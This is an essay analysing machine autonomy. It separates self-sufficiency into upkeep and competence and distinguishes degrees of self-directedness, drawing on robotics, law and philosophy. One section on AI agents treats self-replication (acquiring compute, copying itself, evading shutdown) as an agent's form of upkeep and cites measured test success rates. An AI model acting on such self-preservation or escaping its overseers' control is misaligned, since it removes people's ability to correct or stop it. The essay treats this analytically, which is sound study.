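# Machine autonomy: self-sufficiency, self-directedness, and the difference between task-specific and general autonomy

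## What is meant by calling a machine autonomous

An autonomous machine is, roughly, one that does some part of its work without a person operating it. People apply the word to robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, drones and computer programs, and it appears in the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The word comes from ordinary speech, where it already had two uses.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) treats machine autonomy as having two separate dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control over what it does. Both senses also apply to people and places. French speakers may call a young person *autonome* once they can live alone, and a region is autonomous when it runs its own affairs and the central government has no say in them.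 Both uses come from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other, since an autonomous region may import all its food and electricity, and a sixteen-year-old may be able to live alone but have parents who forbid it.

An *agent*, in the broadest textbook definition, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 AI textbook, is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels or a gripper. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that this definition may exclude nothing, because every program is an agent if its *environment* is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. It is more useful to define the environment as surroundings that the agent both senses and changes, such as the street for a car or the file system for a program. A *task*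 is a piece of work with a result that someone can check. A *goal* is the state of affairs that the agent's actions tend towards, whoever set it.

*Control* is the power to determine what the machine does, and it comes in degrees. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explain the engineers' terms for these degrees. A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for her before continuing, "on the loop" if she watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if she cannot intervene.

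### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers also use "autonomous" for the upper end of a scale of complexity. In the usage that Scharre and Horowitz describe, an old mechanical thermostat is *automatic*, like a toaster or a trip wire, because a change in the surroundings sets off a simple mechanical response. A programmable thermostat is *automated* because it follows more elaborate rules that somebody wrote. Some writers reserve *autonomous* for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from reading the code, such as the Nest "learning thermostat". Bächle's *The age of machine autonomy?* draws the lines in about the same places. There, automatic systems react to a threshold value, automated ones follow detailed human-made rules, and autonomous ones abstract patterns from unfamiliar data and adapt to things that no programmer worked out step by step.

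Scharre and Horowitz concede that there are no clear boundaries between these steps. A bigger problem is that their scale measures complexity, while the everyday word is about operating without human control. All three thermostats heat the house with nobody home. A land mine and a toaster also need no human control once someone has set them going, so by that measure they are about as autonomous as machines get, though they are at the bottom of the scale for complexity. Scharre and Horowitz classed driverless cars as "automated" because they were rule-based systems, while for Bächle they are among the first images that the word "autonomous" calls up. Replacing the hand-written rules in such a car with software that learned from data would move it up a class, even though the degree of human control would stay the same.

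Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, use a list of features to distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation means some supervision, no learning, a fixed set of tasks, no choice of new goals and little unpredictability, while autonomy means the opposite of each. A driverless subway then counts as automatic, however sophisticated its behaviour. The list is weak because these features don't always occur together. A machine can learn under constant supervision or run unsupervised for years without learning anything. Even authors who draw the distinction have trouble keeping to it. Pianca and Santucci point out that Galdon and colleagues carefully separate the two words but then use "levels of automation" and "levels of autonomy" interchangeably. In the debate over weapons, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions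 Don’t Need an Overhaul* makes the same complaint about terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which people use for any weapon that works without constant human control.

Self-learning is best treated as separate from both senses of autonomy. It affects how well people can predict what a machine will do, which matters a good deal, but a self-learning machine can still depend on people for everything and always obey them.

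### Autonomous from whom, and at what

"This machine is autonomous" is incomplete, like "Anna is taller", because it doesn't say what the machine is autonomous from or in what respect. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) reports a fuller form from Castelfranchi and Falcone, who study how software agents depend on one another, in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. This can be made slightly more general as *x is autonomous from y with respect to z*, where y may be a person, an organisation or another machine, and z may be a task, a decision or a resource.

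Sanchis gives a reason for specifying the respect in which an agent is autonomous. If autonomy means acting without anyone's direct intervention and controlling one's own actions and internal state, then no human being fully qualifies, because nobody controls everything that goes on inside them. Yet nobody seriously doubts that people have some autonomy. Sanchis resolves the paradox by applying the claim to a part of the agent instead of the whole. As an example, he built a small program that moved around a network of computers and collected the names of the users logged in on each. He counted it as autonomous with regard to mobility because it could switch travel plans while running, partly at random. He did not count it as autonomous with regard to perception, since it had only one way of perceiving the sites it visited.

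Scharre and Horowitz consider it "meaningless" to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Their example is a car that drives itself from one place to another while a person picks the destination. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) concludes that "full autonomy" is an empty phrase too, since even an aircraft out of radio contact flies a mission that people chose, within limits that people set. Bradshaw and colleagues reach a similar view by considering competence. A thermostat is highly self-sufficient and self-directed at its one small job, but a household model would be of little use as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Since no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation, they regard the term "autonomous system" as a misnomer.

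The examples from here on are a driverless taxi, a drone that inspects bridges, and an AI agent. An AI agent here means software built on a general-purpose AI model that uses tools to carry out many kinds of multi-step tasks. The table fills in the places for a typical version of each example.

| x | is autonomous from y | with respect to z | but not from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | a human driver | steering, braking and changing lanes during a trip | the passenger, who picks the destination; the operating company, which picks the streets; the depot staff, who charge the battery |
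| Inspection drone | a remote pilot | holding its course and avoiding obstacles | the engineer, who picks the bridge and what to photograph; the crew, who replace worn rotors |
| AI agent | a user directing each step | the order of steps and the use of tools within a task, such as repairing a faulty program | the user, who sets the task; the administrator, who grants access to files and accounts; the data centre, which supplies computing power |

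The last column lists two kinds of dependency. The taxi needs help from the depot staff, which limits its self-sufficiency, and the passenger chooses its destination, which limits its self-directedness. Filling in the three places x, y and z therefore doesn't settle whether x does without y's help or without y's control, so a careful speaker has to specify which. The AI agent's row is the hardest to write because nobody can list in advance everything that might go under z.

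### Two definitions side by side

Legal and textbook definitions tend to combine the two senses. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system as, among other things, a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, says this means that the system's actions are to some degree independent of "human involvement" and that the system is to some degree able to run without a person stepping in. It joins the two phrases as if they described a single quantity with levels. The second phrase is about self-sufficiency, or the part of it that consists of being able to do the job. The first leans towards self-directedness because it concerns who takes part in the machine's actions, but "involvement" could mean helping as well as commanding.

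The autonomy requirement in the EU's AI Act is easy to meet. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, exclude only systems that work solely with full manual involvement. A system is independent enough if a person types in the input and it produces an output that nobody exactly specified. A pocket calculator would seem to pass this test, so another part of the definition has to exclude it. An AI system must also infer how to generate its outputs, and the recital sets aside software that merely executes rules written by people. The Commission adds that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", which blurs the distinction between the two requirements. The Act also does not require a machine to have its own goals. Its systems work for "explicit or implicit objectives", and in the Commission's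 reading developers encode the explicit ones, while the implicit ones may come from the training data or the system's interaction with its environment.

The Commission also treats autonomy as distinct from "adaptiveness", its word for self-learning after deployment. An AI system need not be adaptive. This contradicts the usage in which learning distinguishes autonomous machines from automated ones.

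Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. On their definition, an autonomous agent belongs to some environment, which it both perceives and changes as time passes. It does this "in pursuit of its own agenda", and what it does now affects what it will perceive later. The phrase "its own agenda" expresses self-directedness. Just before the formal definition, they also require self-sufficiency, in that "no other entity" need feed the agent its input or interpret and use its output. But in the same passage they weaken much of the force of "own" by allowing the agenda to consist of goals that another agent designed in. They accept that a thermostat qualifies. They exclude a payroll program for two reasons that have little to do with autonomy in either sense: its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then waits for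 the next call.

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, group this definition with those that describe an autonomous machine as choosing its goals free of all constraint. That reads too much into the definition, which also covers a thermostat, whose agenda is whatever temperature somebody set. Their wider claim, that the AI literature has settled on autonomy as independence, is better supported. Jennings and Wooldridge's definition, as Sanchis reports it, has the same two-part form as the recital: an autonomous agent acts without the direct intervention of people or other agents, *and* it controls its own actions and internal state.

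Compared with the three-place relation, the two main definitions have different gaps. In the recital, y is always a human being, so a program that takes all its orders from another program could count as highly autonomous. Franklin and Graesser's formula has no y. Neither definition includes z, which Scharre and Horowitz considered essential.

### Complaints about the word

Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, argued that robotics and AI use "autonomous" in varied ways that share no single concept and mark no distinction that other existing terms don't mark better. He said that biology, philosophy, ethics and law share the concept of making one's own law, and that engineers had deprived themselves of this concept. He thought they would need it because an environment like the human one keeps producing situations that an agent has never met, and a robot that makes its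 own laws will cope with them better than one that merely regulates itself.

There is plenty of evidence for Smithers's charge that the word is used in many different ways. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found one author for whom even a remotely controlled Mars explorer could count as an autonomous agent. Brooks, a pioneer of mobile robots, used the word for untethered machines that carry their energy and computing on board. Others reserved it for robots that devise their own goals. Froese and colleagues also quote Smithers himself, who in 1992 called systems autonomous if they performed particular kinds of task reliably and robustly in particular real environments. That usage is about as loose as the ones he attacked five years later. His contrast with other fields also looks too neat, because Froese and colleagues found that some authors in theoretical biology and neighbouring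 fields tie autonomy to metabolism, while others tie it to any system that constitutes its own identity.

The University of Cape Town's ethics post *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) argues that people should call robots and AI systems "independent" rather than "autonomous". According to the post, autonomy in the Kantian sense requires giving oneself a law, bearing moral responsibility and having free will. Robots and AI systems have none of these, it argues, so calling them autonomous wrongly suggests that they could be morally responsible for what they do. Hooker and Kim make the same distinction between the words, but they would still apply "autonomous" to any future machine that acts on coherent reasons. Bächle sees a practical reason to keep the word, since it lets engineers, lawyers and the public talk to one another, even if they only think they know what it means.

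Switching to "independent" might well help with the moral overtones, but that word can also mean either not needing help or not being controlled. People call a teenager independent when she can manage without her parents' help, and a country independent when no other country rules it.

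## Self-sufficiency as upkeep and as competence

It makes sense to divide a machine's self-sufficiency into two parts. *Upkeep* is its ability to keep itself running, which covers energy, repair and the replacement of parts. *Competence* is its ability to complete a given task in given conditions without help. A solar-powered buoy that reports the water temperature has very little competence but a good deal of upkeep, since it can charge its own battery for years at sea unless barnacles cover its solar panel. A chess program that can beat any human player is highly competent at chess, but it has very little upkeep because it stops if someone pulls the plug.

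The two parts overlap a little, because upkeep sometimes takes skill. A robot vacuum cleaner has to find its dock and line up with it before it can charge, so its upkeep depends on competence at a task. The buoy needs no such skill because the sun shines on the panel whatever the buoy does.

### Upkeep

Much of the theory of upkeep comes from people who compared robots with animals. David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, described an animal's condition as a set of quantities, such as blood oxygen and body fat, some of which have lethal limits. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) draws on his work with Spier for the criterion that a robot, like an animal, must behave so that it never runs up an irrecoverable debt in any vital resource.

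A mobile robot that meets this criterion has to alternate between work and refuelling, which McFarland and Spier called the basic cycle. They showed that a robot could handle a problem with two resources by following a simple rule based on its shortage of each resource and the cues it senses for each. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, object that the rule doesn't involve planning ahead, so it can't account for what the robot loses by switching between activities.

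Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, calls an agent self-sufficient if it meets its demand for every essential resource at every moment, over an extended period and in a given environment. This definition covers only upkeep, and whether an agent meets it depends heavily on the environment. A solar-powered robot easily meets it during the Arctic summer but would presumably fail a few months later. A person on Mars without a spacesuit would fail immediately.

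Pfeifer and Scheier's textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* similarly defines a self-sufficient agent as one that can avoid irrecoverable deficits. In their example, a robot that collects soda cans stays at its charging station while so many cans pile up that it could not clear them all even if it spent all its remaining time collecting. The robot has enough energy but has fallen too far behind on its job, so their definition counts failures of competence as well as failures of upkeep.

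The can collector charges for too long, but a robot can also be too careful about its own survival. Wawerla and Vaughan model a robot that travels between a charging station and a work site and earns a reward while it works. Each unit of delay multiplies the value of the reward by a factor β between 0 and 1. Work done now is therefore worth more than the same work done later, so the robot should never leave the site earlier than it must. That leaves two sensible policies. The robot can stop when it has just enough energy to get back to the charger, or it can work until the battery is flat and stay where it is.

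Let R₀ be the value of the first shift and T the length of a full cycle of charging, travelling and working. A robot that repeats the cycle forever earns

R₀ + β^T·R₀ + β^(2T)·R₀ + … = R₀ / (1 − β^T).

A robot that runs itself flat earns R₀ + R₊, where R₊ is the value of the extra work it does with the energy it would have used to travel back. Running flat is at least as good when

R₊ ≥ R₀ · β^T / (1 − β^T),

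which means that the extra work is worth at least as much as all the later shifts put together. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value over one cycle. Then the later shifts are worth nine times the first, and the robot should go back and recharge. If the reward loses 95% of its value per cycle, as it might when the job is to rescue trapped miners, all the later shifts together are worth only about a twentieth of the first. The energy for the journey back may then be better spent on digging. The model slightly favours going back, because it assumes a robot that never wears out.

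Wawerla and Vaughan conclude that a robot's owner wants work from it and doesn't care how long it lasts, which they call a key difference between robots and animals. McFarland also thought about upkeep in economic terms. He imagined a robot night watchman that has to spot intruders, call for help and still have enough energy for the next night. He placed such robots in a market where people buy only those that pay for themselves.

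Luc Steels, an AI researcher who built robots in Brussels, gave upkeep a much larger role. In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), he proposed that a system's intelligence has to do with whether its behaviour helps maintain it. On this view, behaviour becomes more intelligent when the system can create and use representations, which let it cope with more pressures from its environment.

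He also built an environment that put robots under pressure, which he described in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (1995). Small Lego robots shared a charging station that received a steady flow of energy. Lamps in boxes drew on the same supply, and when all of them were on, there wasn't enough energy left for the robots to recharge. A robot could temporarily disable a lamp by pushing against its box. The robots competed for the charger, but Steels designed the setup so that no robot could survive alone. He wanted to see whether cooperation would emerge among robots that each had to be selfish to keep going.

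Steels's proposal is odd as a definition of intelligence, because a chess program's skill does not count toward its intelligence if playing well does nothing to keep it running. One could answer that playing well does keep it running, since people look after programs they find useful. Lodwich (2016) makes a similar argument about vacuum cleaners in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, an essay he labels opinionated and not peer reviewed. He argues that if the system includes the owners as well as the appliances, vacuum cleaners maintain themselves as a kind of species, because their usefulness leads people to keep making them. But by that standard every product that sells well contributes to its own maintenance, and Steels's proposal would no longer distinguish his robots from household appliances.

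### Robots that run on flies and sewage

The robots in Brussels only had to find a charger, but a group in Bristol tried to build robots that would get their electricity from food. Their EcoBot-II ran on eight microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria from sewage sludge digest food and release electrons to an electrode. For the longest runs, the researchers put one dead fly in each cell. The cells produced far too little power for continuous movement, so they slowly charged a bank of capacitors. When the charge reached an upper threshold, the robot drove towards a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. When the charge fell to a lower threshold, it stopped to recharge. Melhuish and colleagues report that it ran for 12 days and transmitted about every 14 minutes.

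The researchers did most of the upkeep. They loaded the flies, moistened the cells' air-breathing electrodes with artificial seawater every morning, and added rainwater each week to replace what the cells lost. EcoBot-II could not catch food or remove its own waste. The 12 days therefore measure how long it could run on a small supply of fuel, which is impressive for eight flies, but the robot was far from able to maintain itself.

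Its successor took over more of these jobs. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot designed to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, it had 48 fuel cells, and a pump emptied its artificial stomach once a day. It moved along a steel track in a temperature-controlled enclosure, between a supply of wastewater, which served as food, and a supply of tap water. It ran for seven days until a pump broke and people had to step in. During that week it only gathered food to keep itself running. It could do some of its own upkeep but had almost no other competence. Even for upkeep it depended on people, who stocked the enclosure and had to deal with the broken pump.

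### The biological argument that machine goals are borrowed

EcoBot-III did at least depend on its own foraging. Some philosophers and biologically minded roboticists think that this kind of dependence decides whether a goal belongs to a machine or only to the people who built it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Living things produce and maintain themselves.
2. A goal belongs to a system only if the system's own continuation depends on it.
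3. Machines do not depend on their goals in this way.
4. So a machine's goals are borrowed from its designers or users.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) give a careful version of the first premise in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*. They define an autonomous system as several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process depends on at least one of the others, and "precarious" means that a process would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. A living cell is the standard example. Its enzymes help build the membrane, the membrane holds the enzymes together, and neither lasts long without the other.

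Precariousness matters because self-preservation alone is too weak a criterion for autonomy. Lodwich treats autonomy as a system's ability to maintain its structure, and he accepts that a rock then qualifies, since the forces between its atoms hold it in shape. A rock does not qualify under Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition, because a grain of granite would persist without the rest of the rock.

Most of the disagreement should be about the second premise, which rests on the idea that a body constantly at risk of falling apart gives its owner something to lose. Food matters to a dog because the dog will die without it, whereas nothing happens to a driverless taxi if it never reaches the station. This is a plausible account of why anything matters to an animal, but it seems too strict as a test for individual goals. A hunger striker's goal works against her survival, yet few people would say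 that the goal isn't hers. A defender can retreat to a weaker premise, that a system must have *some* goals its continuation depends on before any of its goals can be its own. This allows for the hunger striker, but the defender would still have to explain how a system that owns goals like eating comes to own political goals too, and why ownership couldn't begin in some other way.

For the third premise, Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that a system that cannot regenerate itself, and whose identity a designer has fully specified, can only follow the laws in its design, as a train follows a track. A robot that can learn has the same problem, because at some level somebody else has set a limit on how far it can change. People also have limits they did not choose, but Di Paolo and Iizuka answer that a living thing's limits result partly from its own activity. That makes the difference between people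 and machines one of degree, at least if a machine could ever help produce its own limits.

They think that one could, and they see no contradiction in artificial autonomy. Designers would have to set up conditions in which an identity can form and sustain itself, instead of specifying the system. They also allow that this might happen in patterns of behaviour or social interaction, without any artificial metabolism. Their argument is therefore about the robots that people have built so far. EcoBot-III is an awkward case for it. The robot had to find food to keep running, but its designers specified the foraging, and only its bacteria lived or died depending on the food.

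Tom Ziemke surveyed the biological accounts of autonomy and concluded, as Lodwich reports, that the autonomy of organisms differs from the "artificial autonomy" that engineers pursue. He also took part in an attempt to bring the two closer. In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010) simulated a robot with an artificial metabolism modelled on a batch of microbial fuel cells. They used artificial evolution to produce controllers for the robot, which had to balance its need for two resources, and cyclical states resembling motivation appeared. When the researchers changed the metabolism after the controllers had evolved, the robot became worse at anticipating, even when the change considerably eased its energy constraints.

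Lowe and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that grounding a robot's motivation in its energy needs is critical to adaptivity and cognition. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because most controllers tuned to one set of conditions will do worse in another, whether or not those conditions involve metabolism. A more informative comparison would be with a robot that evolved without energy constraints and faced the same problem.

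The position paper *AGI Needs Hunger* applies the biological argument to current AI. It describes today's systems as good at reasoning and planning but "fundamentally unmotivated", because they optimise objectives that other people specify and are under no pressure to persist. It then claims that artificial general intelligence will need an internal drive based on scarce energy. This claim about competence doesn't follow from the claim about whose goals they are. A machine may be very good at reaching goals that other people gave it, as chess programs were when they surpassed the best human players without such a drive.

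Engineers reply that useful machines don't need goals of their own. Lodwich even claims that industry will never have a motive to build autonomous systems in the biological sense, only highly automated products. The arithmetic of recharging supports this reply, since a robot with a real stake in its own survival might go back to the charger when its owner needed it to keep digging. The reply is convincing about what to build, but it doesn't refute the claim that machine goals are borrowed. Many engineers would happily accept that claim, since a tool is supposed to serve somebody else's purposes. Whether a machine could have final goals, pursued for their own sake, is a question about self-directedness.

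### Competence

A machine is competent at a task, in certain conditions, if it completes the task there without help and reliably enough for the people who depend on the result. A claim of competence therefore needs to specify the task, the conditions and the reliability required. An inspection drone may be competent to photograph the underside of a bridge in daylight and light wind, but not in strong gusts, and it may be poor at detecting cracks in the bridge from those photographs. The reliability required depends on how serious a failure would be. Most people would consider a vacuum cleaner competent if it got stuck under the sofa once a month, but not a taxi that got stuck on a level crossing that often.

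When engineers call a machine autonomous because it manages without help, they are nearly always referring to its competence. Lodwich summarises Beer's survey of how human-robot interaction researchers define autonomy. The recurring abilities are working without permanent control, refining goals, dealing with changing environments, performing cognitive tasks and acting rationally, and the list does not include energy or repair.

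The main reason is probably cost. Mains power costs much less than a skilled operator's attention, so a machine that needs electricity but no operator already saves its owner most of the money. As Wawerla and Vaughan note, most real robot systems never have to decide when to recharge, because they are permanently connected to an energy source. A factory robot arm plugged into the mains is an example. Upkeep can also interfere with competence. A robot with its own digester has to use energy to carry it, and EcoBot-II had to stop and wait between short bursts of activity.

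Upkeep becomes important where nobody can reach the machine. NASA sent its Viking lander to Mars with a small nuclear power source, and gave the rovers Spirit and Opportunity solar panels. Ieropoulos, who led the Bristol group's work on energy, told The Engineer that a robot that makes its own decisions but doesn't manage its own energy lacks "true autonomy". His colleague Alan Winfield claimed in a lecture that most robotics researchers would name energy autonomy as the field's most pressing challenge. Energy autonomy does matter for robots in sewers or on the sea floor, but the definitions that Beer collected suggest that most people in the field mean something else by "autonomy".

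### Upkeep and competence in AI agents

The gap between competence and upkeep, the two parts of self-sufficiency, is even wider in AI agents than in factory robots. An agent can find the fault in a program, repair it and test the repair without help, then switch to a very different task. But it does almost none of its own upkeep. It runs on chips that it cannot make or replace, in a data centre where people arrange the electricity and cooling, and through an account that somebody pays for. Pfeifer and Scheier say that a robot running off a power cable is not self-sufficient, and the same reasoning applies to an AI agent.

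An agent could do some minor upkeep, such as restarting a crashed process or, if someone has given it a means of payment, buying more computing time. These steps help only as long as the people they depend on keep doing their work. Wawerla argues that a robot that relies on a third party for fuel is to that extent under outside control. By the same reasoning, whoever can close an agent's account has some control over it, even if they never use that power.

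Unlike a robot, software can survive by copying itself to another computer instead of repairing the one it is on. Lodwich counts reproduction as a form of self-maintenance and gives the example of a computer virus, which survives the deletion of one copy if others are still running. For an AI agent, then, the closest thing to foraging would be to obtain computing power, put a working copy of itself there and keep that copy running.

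The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of the abilities that self-replication would require. The success rate in its controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% within two years. The Institute cautions against assuming that models could do the same in real conditions, where a cloud company can check who is paying, notice unusual activity and shut the machine down. An agent would also have to complete every step in a row while people were trying to stop it.

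These are tests of competence at tasks that serve upkeep, like the vacuum cleaner's search for its dock. An agent that succeeded at all of them outside the laboratory would no longer need anyone's consent to keep running, but it would still need people's work. Technicians would still replace failed chips and pay the electricity bill, without knowing what they were supporting.

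## Self-directedness and the question of a machine's own goals

Self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, comes in at least three strengths. The weakest is *freedom from steering*, which a machine has if nobody directs it from moment to moment. A stronger form is *freedom from restriction*, which requires that nobody limits in advance what the machine may do and that nobody can overrule it while it is running. The strongest is *choice of final goals*, the goals that a machine pursues for their own sake.

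| | Freedom from steering | Freedom from restriction | Choice of final goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cruise missile with no radio link | Yes, it corrects its own course | None in advance, since the crew load the route and target; after launch nobody can call it back | None |
| Driverless taxi | Yes, during a trip | Little, since the company picks the streets and can take the car out of service | None |
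| AI agent | Yes, within a task | Varies with its permissions, the actions that those in authority allow | It sets many intermediate goals, but the user sets the task |

Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, which makes it dangerous and, in that respect, freer than the taxi or the AI agent. Yet few people would say that it directs itself in any interesting way, because its crew had already decided almost everything that matters.

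Limits that designers build into a machine can matter even when nobody is steering it. The philosopher Michael Wheeler describes a fatal example in his handbook chapter *Autonomy*. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The software was driving, with a safety driver on board. It detected the woman about six seconds before the impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the engineers had left out emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically.

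Many writers distinguish only two strengths of autonomy and leave out restriction. Wheeler contrasts a "milder" autonomy, in which people give a system significant control within its domain, with the full autonomy of a machine that has its own goals. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, similarly calls autonomy weak if a machine chooses how to pursue goals that come from outside, and strong if it sets its own goals and values. The missile and the taxi both count as weakly autonomous, although people can stop only one of them.

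### Control without controlling everything

Wheeler understands self-governance in machines as control over oneself, or over some part of what one does. He uses several points from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Elbow Room* (1984) to explain what control involves. An agent doesn't have to control every cause that acts on it, since by that standard no person would have control either. A footballer can't control the wind, but a skilled one can allow for it, or even exploit it, and still put a free kick where she wants it. A driverless taxi that corrects for a crosswind controls its position in the lane in the same sense.

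Someone who knows how a self-directed agent responds to its surroundings can still control it by changing those surroundings. For example, a prankster who knows that a taxi stops for traffic cones can stop it with a cone. Wheeler thinks this sort of influence need not undermine an agent's basic claim to autonomy.

That seems right for a single cone, since the taxi's own software still works out how to stop safely. But a person who could fake everything the taxi's sensors pick up could send it anywhere in the city without touching the controls, and it would be strange to call that taxi free from outside control. How self-directed a machine is therefore depends partly on how much of its surroundings any one person controls. AI agents are especially exposed to this kind of control because much of what they respond to is text that other people wrote.

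Dennett's remaining points are about giving up control on purpose. A sensible agent lets sudden danger trigger a reflex, because deliberation would take too long. An agent may also leave a choice to chance, as when tennis players spin a racquet to decide who serves, or when someone wants to be unpredictable to an opponent. But randomness doesn't by itself give an agent more control. A taxi that picked its lanes at random would drive much worse than one that picked them by looking at the traffic, and it would be no more self-directed.

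### Three aspects of control, and what they leave out

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) tries to reconcile two conflicting intuitions about autonomy. One is that an agent has little autonomy if its surroundings determine its behaviour. Her example is Herbert Simon's ant, whose complicated path home results from simple reactions to one obstacle after another. The other comes from researchers who built insect-like robots. They thought a robot following an internal plan was a puppet, since a person had written the plan, and they preferred to build robots whose physical structure suited their surroundings.

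Boden's solution is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, with three aspects of control that can vary separately:

- how far the agent's past experience shapes its response to the present situation;
- how far the agent generated the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, as opposed to having them imposed from outside;
- how far the agent can reflect on those mechanisms and change them selectively.

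Experience gives an agent a kind of individuality. Two robots that leave the factory identical may respond differently to the same obstacle a year later. But this individuality is a doubtful measure of freedom from control, because people can control an agent by choosing its experiences. A guide dog learns much of its behaviour from experience, most of which its trainer arranged for a purpose.

Boden illustrates self-generated mechanisms with Boids, Craig Reynolds's simulated birds. Each Boid follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the average velocity of nearby Boids, and move towards the centre of the nearby group. The resulting flock divides around an obstacle and rejoins on the far side, though none of the rules refers to a flock. In another of her examples, simulated insect-like robots evolved to fit a task. If a robot didn't need its whiskers, its artificial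 brain could lose its connections to them, and the eyes could take over the spare capacity. Engineers set the task but did not plan this rewiring. As Wheeler points out, some chemical reactions also organise themselves, so self-organisation can't be enough for autonomy.

Boden found insects and neural networks of little use as models of reflection. She thought that conscious deliberation needs step-by-step processing, which traditional AI programs with explicit rules modelled better. Today's AI agents run on neural networks, yet they can write out a plan, criticise it and revise it. They do this step by step, producing one piece of text after another, so Boden may have been right that deliberation needs a sequence of steps but underestimated the ability of neural networks to produce one. Revising a plan this way usually does not change the underlying network.

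For Wheeler, full autonomy requires the ability to form a life-plan of one's own and to revise it as new experience and evidence come in. His main complaint is that an agent could score highly on all three aspects without this ability. Boden's account comes close, because an unusual learning history might produce unusual goals, and an agent that can modify its own mechanisms might also modify its outlook. But the account doesn't require either outcome. A chess program could learn from its own games, develop strategies that nobody had designed, and examine and correct its own way of searching for moves, while still pursuing the goal of winning at chess.

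Wheeler admits that demanding a life-plan of one's own raises hard questions about what makes a plan the agent's own and whether making one requires consciousness. He suggests starting with the easier question of whether an AI system could take on new *pro-attitudes*, roughly the values, preferences and beliefs by which an agent approves of things. He cites work by Niker and colleagues, who propose that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method for updating the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. AI researchers have long used Bayesian methods, so the mechanism at least exists.

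Bayesian inference works better for revising beliefs than for revising values, because it needs a hypothesis that makes some observations more likely than others. "It will rain tomorrow" does this, but "fame is worth having" doesn't obviously predict anything. A woman who wants to be famous may learn that famous people are often miserable, but this gives her a reason to change her mind only if she also cares about being happy. Evidence can change one value through another, but this leaves open how the most basic values could change.

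### Where self-generated goals belong

Some computer scientists make the ability to generate goals the defining mark of autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, sort everything into a hierarchy, which they write out in a formal language for specifying software. In plain terms it is:

object = a set of possible actions + a set of perceivable features

agent = an object + at least one goal

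autonomous agent = an agent + at least one motivation

An agent in this sense need not be intelligent. A coffee cup on a shelf is only an object, but it becomes a customer's agent when it holds her coffee, because it serves her goal of storing it. A waiter who finds a half-full cup has to work out whether it is still anybody's agent before taking it away.

The cup gets its goal from the customer. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never start, so Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate goals for themselves. They generate these goals from *motivations*, which, unlike goals, don't describe a particular state of the world. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

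In a later chapter, *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe contrast this view with the more common one that autonomy is independence. Independence comes in degrees. Barber and Martin, whom they cite, measure an agent's autonomy by its share in a decision. An agent that decides alone has full autonomy, and one that only takes orders has none. When several agents decide together, each has less autonomy the more of them there are. But an agent either has the ability to generate goals or lacks it. An agent with this ability stays autonomous even when it needs other agents' help to reach its goals, and it may adopt their goals to further its own. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe still regard independence as a useful practical approximation to autonomy.

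It isn't obvious whether this view belongs under self-sufficiency or self-directedness, the two senses of autonomy that Bradshaw and colleagues separate. One reason to place it under self-sufficiency is that Luck and d'Inverno call these agents autonomous because they do not depend on the goals of others, which makes goals sound like a resource that a machine can either produce itself or get from outside. Another is that the view describes the machine without comparing its power to anyone else's.

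The case for self-directedness is stronger for final goals. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe would count a machine that generated its own goals as autonomous, even if it were so bad at achieving them that it needed constant help. Whoever sets a machine's final goals also has a good deal of control over what it does. A factory owner who could adjust a robot's motivations would control it even if she never gave it an order.

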